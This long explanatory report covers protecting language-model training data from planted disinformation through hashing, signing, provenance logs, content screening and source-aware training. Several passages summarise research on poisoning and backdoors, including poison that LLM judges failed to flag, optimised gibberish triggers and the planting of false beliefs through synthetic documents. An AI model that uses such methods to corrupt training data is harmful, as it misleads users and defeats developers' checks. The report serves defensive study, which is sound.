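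The tree also allows short proofs. Suppose an auditor has only the root and wants to confirm that the *Halvik Courier*'s story was in the dataset. The developer supplies the story and 20 other hashes, one from each level of the tree. The auditor hashes the story, combines the result with the first of the 20, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final value equals the root, the story was in the dataset. The 20 hashes total 640 bytes, and the auditor sees none of the other 999,999 documents.

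*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the general rule that the proof for a dataset of *n* documents needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. The proof therefore grows very slowly as the dataset grows. Common Crawl's release for November 2026 has 2.2 billion pages, so its proof needs 32 hashes.

Each document's hash can also cover its metadata. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the lowest level of the tree includes the source, licence and processing record of every example. Relabelling a Pravda article as a Reuters one would then change the root, but a label that was wrong from the start would go undetected.

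Proving that a document was *not* in the dataset is harder. If the curator sorts the tree by web address, a developer could show that the dataset holds no pages from the *Courier*'s domain by producing two neighbouring entries, one on each side of where those pages would be. This would not rule out copies of the story from other sites.

A root also doesn't show that a model was trained on the dataset in question. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its records prove only their own integrity, not that the training was carried out correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that fine-tuning used only committed examples without revealing those examples, but pretraining involves vastly more computation. Repeating the training run wouldn't settle the question either. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain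 of AI Systems* that training the same model twice doesn't produce identical files, so the hash of a finished model doesn't show how it was made.

### Signing each stage

Most changes to training data are legitimate. Each time Olmo 3's developers filtered or deduplicated their web text, for example, the files no longer matched their earlier hashes. A chain of custody therefore has to record authorised changes as well as detect unauthorised ones. At each stage, the team can sign a short statement containing the root hash of the input data, the software version and the root hash of the output. The next stage checks the signature before it starts.

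*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows why this matters inside an organisation. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars in a set of about 9,600 vehicle sound recordings. A small model trained on the altered data mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks were rare in the test. Monitoring only that score would have missed the change, whereas a signed root would have exposed it before training began. The 48 recordings were more than a quarter of all the trucks in the training data, so the result doesn't show that so few edits would affect a language model. But anyone who can write to a developer's storage can concentrate changes on a narrow subject in the same way, without getting past any web filters.

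The NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that the developer store each altered item as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. They also advise the developer to check the database's certificate before a training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database. An expired certificate can therefore trigger a full audit even when no data has been altered.

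Signatures don't protect against an insider who is entitled to sign or an intruder with a stolen key, because either can alter the data and sign it again so that it passes every check. The signature still identifies the key, so investigators can start there and treat other files signed with it as suspect.

### Lineage records and bills of materials

A *lineage record* links a dataset to its sources and processing steps. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS save numbered versions of a dataset, so a developer can identify which version a model used. A *bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of a product's components. One common format, CycloneDX, covers models and datasets and is now an international standard, ECMA-424, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

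These records are most useful after somebody has exposed a planted source, because they show which datasets and models need attention. They detect little by themselves. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case where such records were missing. In late 2023, Stanford researchers identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and nobody could list all the image generators trained on it or its derivatives. A developer who learned that a licensed archive contained the Halvik story would have the same problem without a record of which models used that archive.

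A complete record of a dataset's lineage is hard to maintain. Datasets have several parent datasets, which often belong to different organisations, and Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the existing frameworks for signed software records can't represent this. A supplier may also change how it cleans its data without telling anyone, which leaves the record out of date.

Few developers publish even basic provenance information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Only 7.1% named a training dataset, and 29.6% named the model they were built from. Many of these models are hobbyists' experiments, as 92% had no "likes", so disclosure may be more common among widely used models. The descriptions are also unverified statements by uploaders, so they don't meet the standard in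 *Caleta*, which reserves the term "authenticated provenance" for cases where a trusted channel establishes who supplied a file.

### Public logs

Even with a signed root, users must still trust the curator, who could sign one version of a dataset for most people and another for a chosen target, or quietly replace last year's root. An *append-only log* makes this much harder. It is a public list where anyone can see new entries and nobody can remove old ones undetected, because each new state of the log depends on the hashes of everything before it. Browsers already use such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates, and Carlini and colleagues propose the same for datasets. If a curator logs every root, two users can confirm that they received the same data, and the curator can't later deny what it published.

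Sigstore is a free system for signing software. According to *Sentry* (2025), signers prove who they are by logging in through an identity provider, and Sigstore records the identity and signature in a public log, which users check when they verify a file. The same method works for datasets and models.

A log exposes misconduct only if somebody reads it. If an intruder signs a false dataset with a stolen account, the log entry will look normal until the account's owner notices a signature they didn't make. Curators also sometimes have to delete material, for example at a court's request. They can remove the document and keep its hash, but later users can't check what it contained.

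### What governments ask for

The NSA, CISA and partner agencies officially recommended most of these controls in May 2025. They ask curators to publish hashes, recheck listed pages periodically, and remove or flag those that have changed. They advise users to verify the hashes and sign the dataset when it arrives. They also suggest that organisations buying a finished model consider demanding a formal certificate that the provider's systems are free from known compromised data. Providers can give this certificate much more easily because it does not cover planted claims that nobody has discovered yet.

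The agencies say that an organisation without the resources to check an ordinary web crawl should not use one "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented". Taken literally, this rules out Common Crawl for most small developers. The agencies also describe filtering at web scale as a best-effort task for which they can't prescribe exact methods, so even a well-funded developer can't tell when it has done enough.

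A model bought from another organisation may also have been trained on altered data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US intelligence research programme that spent several years looking for backdoors in finished models. It concludes that no single organisation can in practice vet all the outside data and models it uses, and that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely. It recommends combining provenance checks with careful sourcing, filtering and monitoring.

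None of this advice is binding, and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. In its 2024 secure-development profile for generative AI, NIST asks developers to check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, and to track the data's provenance where known.

The EU's AI Act is law, but less specific. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to take measures against manipulation of training data "where appropriate". An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

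The duties on general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025, mostly concern documentation, and a developer could meet them all without publishing any hashes. Developers must record the type and provenance of their training data and how they curated it, and show this to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also protect those models with adequate cybersecurity.

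### Models are signed more often than data

Adoption of signing has gone furthest with finished models, rather than the data collected to train them. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, worked with Google and others on a common format for signing models. NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, have both built in the format. NVIDIA has used it to sign all its own models in NGC since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

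Such a signature protects the user against a model that somebody swapped or altered after the developer signed it. It does not protect against planted text that the model learned earlier, so a model trained on 40,000 Pravda pages could still carry a valid signature.

The clearest changes for datasets are the hashes added to six image datasets and the hash files in Wikimedia's exports. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites a proposal, still in draft, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, for signed records that run from training data to a model's output.

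### Signatures that have to last

Some archives may have to serve as evidence for decades, for example in a dispute over what data a model released in 2026 was trained on. A large quantum computer would break the most common signature schemes, allowing an attacker to sign a false record and date it to 2026. Dahme calls this threat "harvest-now, forge-later", after the practice of storing encrypted messages in the hope of decrypting them later. The comparison slightly overstates the danger, because an archive's owner can re-sign its records with a newer scheme at any time before the old one fails, while nobody can protect an encrypted message that an adversary has already copied.

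The NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend quantum-resistant signatures for training data, and NIST published two standards for them in 2024. Dahme uses one of these, ML-DSA. At the strength Dahme chose, each signature takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a popular older scheme. Signing a million documents separately would add 3.3 gigabytes, but signing a single Merkle root that covers them all adds only 3.3 kilobytes, so signature size is no reason to delay adopting ML-DSA.

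Hashes should age better than signatures. Dahme notes that SHA-256 would keep 128 bits of security against the best known quantum attack, which is still far out of reach. Existing Merkle trees can therefore stay as they are, and the owner needs to renew only the signature on the root. The owner would also be wise to leave dated copies of the root with several independent institutions. If a national library recorded the root in 2026, that record would remain good evidence after the original signature became worthless, even if mathematicians broke the signature scheme before anyone could replace it.

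### A faithful copy of a false story

If a developer applies all these controls to the *Halvik Courier*'s story, anyone can prove years later that the dataset contained exactly the words the *Courier* published. The controls would not detect that the story was false, because it was already false when the crawler collected it.

These checks can even block a correction. If a regional newspaper repeats the *Courier*'s story and a week later replaces it with a retraction at the same address, a downloader that checks hashes will discard the retraction because the page has changed. A stored snapshot will still contain the original article. The developer could accept changed pages from publishers it trusts, but it would then also accept anything an intruder put on their sites. If the newspaper signs its articles, the signatures can show that both versions came from its newsroom, but not which of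 them is true.

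## Screening documents for planted claims

A person or a program has to read the *Courier*'s false story to catch it. Developers already run every document they collect through several filters, but these mostly judge style. Researchers have also built screens for poisoned data, fake news and false claims, which work well on garbled text but much less well on the prose that a disinformation contractor publishes.

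### What ordinary filters measure

The simplest filters count features of the text, and any competent news story passes them. The Olmo 3 pipeline, for example, requires a page to have more than a 65% chance of being English, according to a language detector, and to contain at least two very common words such as "the". When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication step, the same number of planted comments survived, presumably because each comment was on a different page.

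Quality filters come closer to judging content. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes two common designs. Developers choose a reference collection of good writing, then either train a small classifier to recognise similar text or train a language model on the collection and measure each document's perplexity (how unpredictable its text is to the model). Both designs define quality as resemblance to the reference collection.

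Filters that favour text resembling a reference collection don't necessarily favour accurate text, even though these collections often consist of Wikipedia, books and newswire, which are fairly accurate. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested the filter behind GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and found that its scores did not correlate with factuality. Among American high school newspapers, the filter favoured those from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. A filter like this could rank a contractor's polished story above an honest report from a poor town. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a newer set of web filters, acknowledges that they don't verify facts and may keep misinformation.

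Style alone can change whether a quality filter accepts a document. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. Three widely used quality classifiers, which score text from 0 to 5, gave the rewritten pages an average of 1.5 to 1.6, up from about 1.2. With the usual cutoff of 3, 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. This is a modest weakness, but the imitation encyclopedias in the Project 2026 plans would already be written in the favoured style.

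The classifiers' training is partly at fault, because they learn from grades that a larger language model assigned. Human annotators graded 100 pages by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller.

### Text that looks unusual

Some poisoned text is easy to spot because it is gibberish. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for the owner of a dataset to find out whether somebody has trained a model on it. The owner adds specially optimised text, which teaches the model a secret response without containing that response. The method worked when the added text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. This text is mostly a jumble of unrelated words, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated every sample as low quality.

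The paper also says that a perplexity filter would catch the samples, but the evidence for this is weaker. The samples had an average perplexity of 8.6 under a Llama model, but the paper gives no figure for ordinary text, so a reader can't tell how much good text the filter would also remove. The well-known experiment with 250 documents also relied on random tokens, so an ordinary quality filter might have removed some of those documents before training.

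Fluent poisoned text is harder to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and flag whatever deviates from it. The poisoned examples were ordinary-looking questions and answers on the right subject. The researchers ran each detector on the questions alone, the answers alone and the two together, and most of these combinations found no poisoned examples. A well-written false story about Halvik's water would be just as inconspicuous, because it would differ from normal text only in being false.

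A detector can also look for patterns across many documents, since poisoning usually takes multiple examples that push a model in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (2026) applies this idea to captioned images. It suppressed a wide range of attacks across 19 test set-ups without requiring the share of bad data to be known in advance. However, it also discarded good examples from collections that contained no poison. The method may not transfer to news, where hundreds of honest articles about one event also share a pattern.

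### Fake-news classifiers

A more direct approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of real and fake news. Published accuracies often exceed 98%. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined one of the most popular datasets for this task, which combines 21,417 Reuters articles with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. All the real articles therefore come from a single publisher that supplied none of the fake ones.

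Verma trained a classifier to separate real news articles from fake ones using only each article's subject label. It got a perfect score because the real articles, which came from Reuters, each had one of two labels that no fake article had. The name "Reuters" also appeared in the text of 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19% of the test articles were exact copies of articles in the training set.

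Removing all these clues lowered the classifier's F1 score only from 0.994 to 0.981. F1 combines the share of fakes the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The word "said" and the names of weekdays were among the strongest remaining signs of a real article, while "video" and "featured image" suggested a fake. After Verma deleted the 1,000 most telling words, the score was still 0.926. The classifier had learned to recognise Reuters' house style, which runs through whole articles, so deleting words can't remove it.

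House style gave the classifiers little help on unfamiliar material. In the standard test, the best simple classifier wrongly flagged 0.6% of the real articles. When Verma trained it on some topics and tested it on others, the figure rose to about 5.5%. DistilBERT, a larger neural network, beat the simple classifier on familiar topics. On new topics it labelled almost everything fake, and only 15% of the articles it flagged were fake. Verma also tried the classifiers on 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. All of them ranked the statements little better than chance, and labelling every statement true would have been more accurate. The statements averaged only 18 words, against 415 for the articles, which may explain some of the failure.

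A classifier of this kind could recognise more articles from publishers like those it trained on, but an exclusion list does that more transparently. The classifier is least reliable on the documents a developer most needs it to screen. It could easily label Doppelgänger's articles real because the sites imitate real newspapers, and it could label the Halvik resident's accurate blog post fake because the post has the informal style of the "fake" class.

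### Language models as judges

A large language model can assess a document's content, which a small classifier trained on style can't. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested large language models and several other screens on poisoned sets of short questions and answers. The individual examples looked harmless, but training on them made a model's answers markedly favour a particular person, country or religion. The researchers measured how often the model named this planted favourite when asked, for example, for its favourite country. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

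They tried eleven defences, one of which was really a control. The ranges below cover four planted favourites:

| Defence | How often GPT-4.1 Mini named the planted favourite |
|---|---|
| Control: remove 10% of examples at random | 36–78% |
| Flag unusual word frequencies (two versions) | 34–84% |
| Judge that looks for suspicious themes | 34–74% |
| Judge that knows the method and the target | 32–68% |
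| Paraphrase every answer | 22–52% |
| Four methods that look for clusters and outliers | 30–82% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the same poison | 0–56% |

Language-model judges had found every poisoned example from five older attacks, but no judge or word count flagged more than 6% of the new poisoned examples. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so it did no better than chance at detecting the new poison.

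In Draganov and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the rate by at least half compared with the control for three of the four favourites, although the rate rose for the fourth. These figures are more encouraging than the researchers' description of the benefit as marginal. Each result comes from 50 questions, so small differences could be noise.

This experiment is a poor guide to planted news for two reasons. First, its training sets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, while hostile text makes up a tiny share of a web crawl. This matters because when the researchers diluted the sets, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Second, the planted trait was a preference that no example had to state, whereas a lie about Halvik's water has to mention the water, so a judge has something to find. The closest parallel in news is slanted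 coverage that contains no false sentence.

A judge's main weakness in screening news is its limited information. A model whose training ended in 2025 has no information about what happened in Halvik in 2026, and if it learned the false story during training, it may treat the story as confirmed. It can still flag an unsupported accusation or an anonymous source, but honest early reports of a real scandal have those features too.

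Running a judge over a whole corpus is also expensive. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Russian search company Yandex, estimates that one pass with an 8-billion-parameter classifier would take more than 200,000 GPU-hours, or more than $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Yandex instead used a cascade, in which cheaper models discard most documents before the large one reads the rest. This cut the cost more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. But Yandex was looking for useful text. A cascade for planted claims would need a cheap first stage that can identify suspicious pages, and the small classifiers available are poor at this.

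### Checking claims against a knowledge base

Software can also check claims against a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug linked to a disease by the relation "treats". The program extracts the claim from a sentence and looks for a matching link.

Alber and colleagues tested such screening on medical misinformation in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, harmful answers increased by 4.8% while scores on standard tests stayed the same. A check against a knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These two figures imply that about four in five of its alarms were correct.

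However, the check screened the answers of poisoned models in a simulation, not training documents, according to NYU Langone, the academic hospital where the team works. That supports using it to monitor a medical chatbot, but cleaning a corpus is harder because a web page may contain dozens of claims, and an article that debunks a falsehood usually quotes it. Harmful answers were also common enough in the simulation for most alarms to be right, whereas planted pages are very rare in a web crawl.

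This method suits medicine because experts maintain databases of medical facts that change slowly, but no database records what is in Halvik's water on the day a story about it appears. If the program finds no matching link, the claim may be false or just new, so a developer who removed every unconfirmed claim would lose all original reporting.

Checking only the figures in a document can also miss planted claims. In the bushfire study, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number of people in the false posts separately from the wording. Models trained on the misleading wording still claimed that people had been arrested for arson, even when the text gave the correct count of 24. A program that compared only the number with police records would have approved those texts.

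### Near-copies, comments and page history

Comparing pages can reveal that the same story appears on 300 of them, which no single page would show. To find rewritten copies, software can split each document into overlapping runs of words and compare the runs. Two identical 100-word articles share all 96 of their five-word runs. Changing ten evenly spaced words in one article breaks five runs per change, leaving 46 shared runs. The two articles now contain 146 different runs in total, so their overlap is 46 ÷ 146, or 32%. A developer who treats only pairs with an overlap of 80% or more as duplicates would keep both articles. A lower threshold catches more copies but also merges separate reports that quote the same press release. Waight and colleagues could use a low threshold because they already had the Chinese government's scripts for comparison. Translated copies, like many of Pravda's,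 share almost no runs with the original.

Copying alone doesn't prove manipulation. The collection that Verma audited has 6,026 duplicate texts among the fake articles and only 225 among the real ones, but the real ones came directly from Reuters, whereas on the open web hundreds of newspapers legitimately reprint the same Reuters report. Telling such newspapers apart from a network of fake sites takes evidence from outside the text, such as when the sites were registered and who hosts them. A safer use of near-copy detection is to keep one or two versions of each story. This reduces the advantage a campaign gets from volume and does little harm to an honest news agency.

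Graf and colleagues propose three other measures, which they have not tested. All three deal with text that outsiders add to someone else's page, so none would stop an article on the *Courier*'s own site.

*Comment-aware extraction* separates reader comments from the main text and either drops them or filters them separately. Planted comments could then no longer pass the filter just because the article above them is acceptable. Software that recognised WordPress's usual layouts would cover most pages with comments. But dropping all comments would lose useful material, especially on forums, where the replies are the content.

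*Provenance-aware filtering* gives less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By Graf and colleagues' counts, that would affect only about 0.8% of a crawl, but it misses posts by contractors who are willing to register accounts.

The remaining proposal is to compare each page with its copy from an earlier crawl and treat newly added user text as riskier. More than a quarter of the pages in the November 2025 crawl were new to Common Crawl, so they had no earlier copy to compare. New comments are also weak evidence of planting by themselves, because honest readers add them every day. The same claim about Halvik appearing under fifty old articles in one month would be stronger evidence.

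### One planted page in 50,000

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a developer screens a crawl of two billion pages, and one in 50,000 contains a planted claim. Pravda's English-language pages could have made up roughly that share of one crawl at most. Suppose also that the detector flags 95% of planted pages (its sensitivity) and 1% of all other pages (its false-positive rate), and the developer removes everything it flags.

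| | Planted pages | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| In the crawl | 40,000 | 1,999,960,000 |
| Removed | 38,000 | 19,999,600 |
| Kept | 2,000 | 1,979,960,400 |

The detector removes about 526 good pages for every planted one. Only 0.19% of the pages it flags are planted:

38,000 ÷ (38,000 + 19,999,600) ≈ 0.0019.

There are too many flagged pages to check by hand. At one minute each, they would take one person 167 years of full-time work. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0019% for half of the flagged pages to be planted.

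Removing them automatically is more feasible than the ratio of 526 to 1 suggests, because a developer who discards most of a crawl anyway can lose another 1%. The harm depends on which pages are in that 1%. Random errors would hardly affect the model, but a fake-news detector is more likely to make mistakes on political reporting, informal local sites and articles that quote a false claim to correct it. These include the accurate accounts that compete with planted ones, and on a subject with only 30 accurate pages, losing ten would matter. Verma similarly argues that misinformation is rare enough in news generally for wrongly suppressed journalism to be the main harm.

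A 1% false-positive rate is also optimistic. Verma's simple classifier had a rate of about 5.5% on new topics, and a filter with that rate would remove 110 million good pages from this crawl. The basic judge in *Phantom Transfer* wrongly flagged 7.8% of clean examples, though these were short answers rather than web pages.

The same detector is far more useful when the developer already knows which claim to look for. In the invented Halvik crawl, 420 of the 450 pages about the town's water were false. With the same error rates, the detector would remove 399 of the false pages and probably no more than one accurate page, which would cut the false share from 93% to about 41%. But someone has to notice the story first, and the error rates might well be worse on this subject because the accurate pages discuss the same claim in very similar words.

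## Training models to weigh sources, and removing falsehoods they have learned

No screen catches every planted claim, so some false text will get into the training data. That text would do less harm if a model could learn from it without adopting its claims, as a historian learns from propaganda. Researchers have tried this by giving the model the source of each text, or a statement that the text is false.

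### Adding the web address

In ordinary pretraining, a model receives the text of each page without its web address, so only the wording distinguishes a Reuters report from a *Courier* story. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's domain name in front of every document. They trained the model to predict the document but not the domain name. They left the domain names out for the last 10% of training because chatbot users don't supply them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten general tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to match it.

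*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared web addresses with other labels on a model of similar size. With addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format gave no clear benefit, and adding the quality score to the address removed the gain. Addresses raised test scores when five worked examples preceded each question (47.8% against 46.7%), but barely did so without them (46.9% against 46.7%). Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain reported earlier from dropping addresses at the end of training, possibly because their data and tests differed.

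Neither paper establishes why addresses work better than quality scores. A likely reason is that an address adds information the text lacks, whereas a model can largely infer a quality score from the page's own words. The scores also varied little, since pages that scored below 3 out of 5 had already been removed from the dataset.

A model can learn faster without learning which sources to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7%, so the model didn't need to recognise respected names, only to see which documents belonged together. They suggest that it may learn which groups of documents are useful, or may just organise the text better without distinguishing its quality. Only learning which groups are useful would help against propaganda, and neither paper tested whether the models repeated fewer false claims from poor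 sources.

The addresses give developers some control over answers. On commonsense questions, the model scored 7.3 points higher when the prompt began with a trivia site's address than when it began with 4chan's, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. But a model that writes like a reliable site may still repeat a claim it learned from an unreliable one.

### Learning whom to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested trust more directly. They replaced famous people's names with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking each alias to a person. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with questions and answers in the same training data, while those with the second always contradicted them. The researchers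 then trained the model on new statements that had no matching questions and answers. The model's answers reflected the new statements more when they carried the first tag.

The difference was small, but it grew with model size. It suggests that a model can learn a source's reliability from its record, without a human rating. But the model also learned some of what the unreliable source stated. In one test, statements with a tag new to the model affected its answers even more than statements with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result. If it holds for real websites, a newly registered domain such as the *Courier*'s would start with an advantage.

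If a label reliably accompanies the truth in training, a model can learn to follow the label even when it is wrong. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained models on multiple-choice questions in which a high score always marked the right option. When they moved the score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, and an instruction to ignore the score barely helped. The same models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly without any scores, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. In a further test, a model trained with scores that marked the right option only half the time followed a misplaced score on about 5% of questions.

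These were quiz questions, labelled with scores rather than publishers. But a model that learned to accept everything under a news agency's name would presumably also accept a story that an intruder published under that name.

### The SMeL Test

Finished models often fail to discount poor sources, even when the source is in front of them. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, had GPT-4o write documents in the styles of an encyclopedia, a newspaper, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy tracts. The documents described invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could answer from memory, and each carried a label naming its source. The instructions told models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives failure rates for three of the models, with ranges across the different sources:

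| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only source is unreliable | over 99% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Give the reliable source's figure when two sources conflict | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Keep the unreliable source's claim out of a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

The highest rates for summaries are less worrying than the rest because they involve Reddit, which is often accurate. The failures on the first task are harder to excuse because every model could identify the better source when asked about it separately, yet most repeated a figure from fan fiction when no other source was available. In a version with real news articles, Gemini identified Reuters as more trustworthy than an unknown source but declined to choose between their accounts of the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Models that reason before answering did much better when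 two sources conflicted.

The models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test also covers text that a model reads while answering, not text it trained on, and a search tool could rank the sources before the model reads them. Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that pretraining without source information partly explains the poor results, and they suggest adding source addresses to the training text. The models trained that way so far are too small and have had too little post-training to show whether this helps.

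### How deeply a false fact can take hold

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues planted false facts in models that had already been trained and measured how firmly those facts held. They count a model as believing a claim if it uses the claim the way it uses facts from its original training.

For each of 24 false facts, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, then revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents about a single fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried persuasive instructions in the prompt and AlphaEdit, a method that directly changes the model's internal numbers associated with a statement.

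One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether it affected related tasks, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just trained on something false, asking it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having another model argue against it over four turns. They also used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to check whether the planted claim resembled statements the model treated as true.

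AlphaEdit failed on almost every measure. Instructions in the prompt changed the model's answers on related tasks, but the model often abandoned the false claim when challenged. After training on documents, it usually kept to the claim, sometimes citing invented evidence from the documents. Extra reasoning made little difference, and a reasoning model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The false facts persisted at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones. Although the documents were all in English, the effect was the same when the researchers asked questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

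The result depended mostly on how plausible the fact was:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did it take hold? | Did a disclaimer weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Yes, and a stricter probe could not tell it from a true fact | Little or not at all |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | Yes, and three of five passed the stricter probe | Little or not at all |
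| Technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes, but the stricter probe usually detected it | Little or not at all |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Partly, and it often gave way under scrutiny | Yes |

The stricter probe came from a separate experiment on a smaller model. A probe that separates planted facts from true ones may be detecting quirks of synthetic documents, so its success doesn't prove that the model treats the planted facts as false.

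Planted news, such as the Halvik story, mostly resembles the first two rows. But the experiment gave each claim far more weight than a real campaign could expect. Half the documents in the final training run, about 20 million tokens, repeated the claim.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the results hardly changed. It mattered much more that the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly. This doesn't contradict the experiment with tags, where the model first saw which tag was reliable. Nothing in the cake documents showed the model that a famous institution was more reliable than an invented one.

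### Warning labels in training text

The disclaimers in the table appeared at the top of every document. One version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another also listed the false parts, and a third attributed the text to "Makebelievistan". When asked, models readily identified such documents as false, but models trained on them still learned all but the most absurd false claims.

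A different kind of label worked when the researchers rewrote the material as conversations, each beginning with a summary of the false facts and an instruction to pretend they were true. After this training, the model no longer gave the false answers when the instruction was removed. Adding the same instruction to ordinary documents helped less. The researchers think the model had learned the material as part of a role, separate from its normal answers.

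Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model for safety tests that would accept any claim placed in a special tag. They put a one-sentence false fact in a tag before each training document. The model could read the tag but wasn't trained to predict it. After training on 10,000 facts, a model with 8 billion parameters acted on new facts in the tag 86% of the time on simple questions, up from 9%.

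The results without the tag are more useful to defenders. When training included ordinary questions and answers and used a low learning rate (which limits how much each step changes the model), belief in the false facts stayed at its original level when the tag was absent. Higher learning rates made the false facts leak into untagged answers. Training on the documents alone caused leaks at every rate tested, with scores from 0.56 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 means every answer followed the false fact.

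This shows that training can tie a claim to a context, so that the claim mostly stays out of answers elsewhere. It doesn't show that warnings work, because the tag stated the fact without calling it false, and Sutradhar and Roger also tagged true facts so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. One possible reason for the result is that a model can predict much of the document from the sentence in the tag, and so has less to memorise. This can't be the whole explanation, because Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer also summarised the false story and barely helped with plausible facts. Masking isn't enough either. Their documents already had a short masked tag, which made the model less likely to mention the claim in unrelated conversations but didn't stop it giving the false answer when asked.

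Similar methods exist for unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes taking training examples that display a bad trait and adding an instruction that asks for it, which makes the trait weaker when the instruction is absent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) points out that users can bring the trait back by typing a similar instruction, and solves this with an artificial word that the developer removes before release, so nobody can type it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) ties hazardous biological knowledge to a special marker and trains the model to refuse questions about it when the marker is absent. None of these papers tests its method on false news.

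All such labels require somebody to identify the false text first, and a developer who has done that can usually delete it instead. Labelling makes more sense for a developer who wants a model to recognise propaganda and explain it to users.

### Is full retraining the only cure?

A developer who discovers the *Courier*'s story after training can delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This is the most thorough and expensive repair, since a model like Olmo 3 would have to process another 5.9 trillion tokens. It can still fail, because the new model could learn the same story from copies on other sites. For a single false claim, a cheaper repair may be enough.

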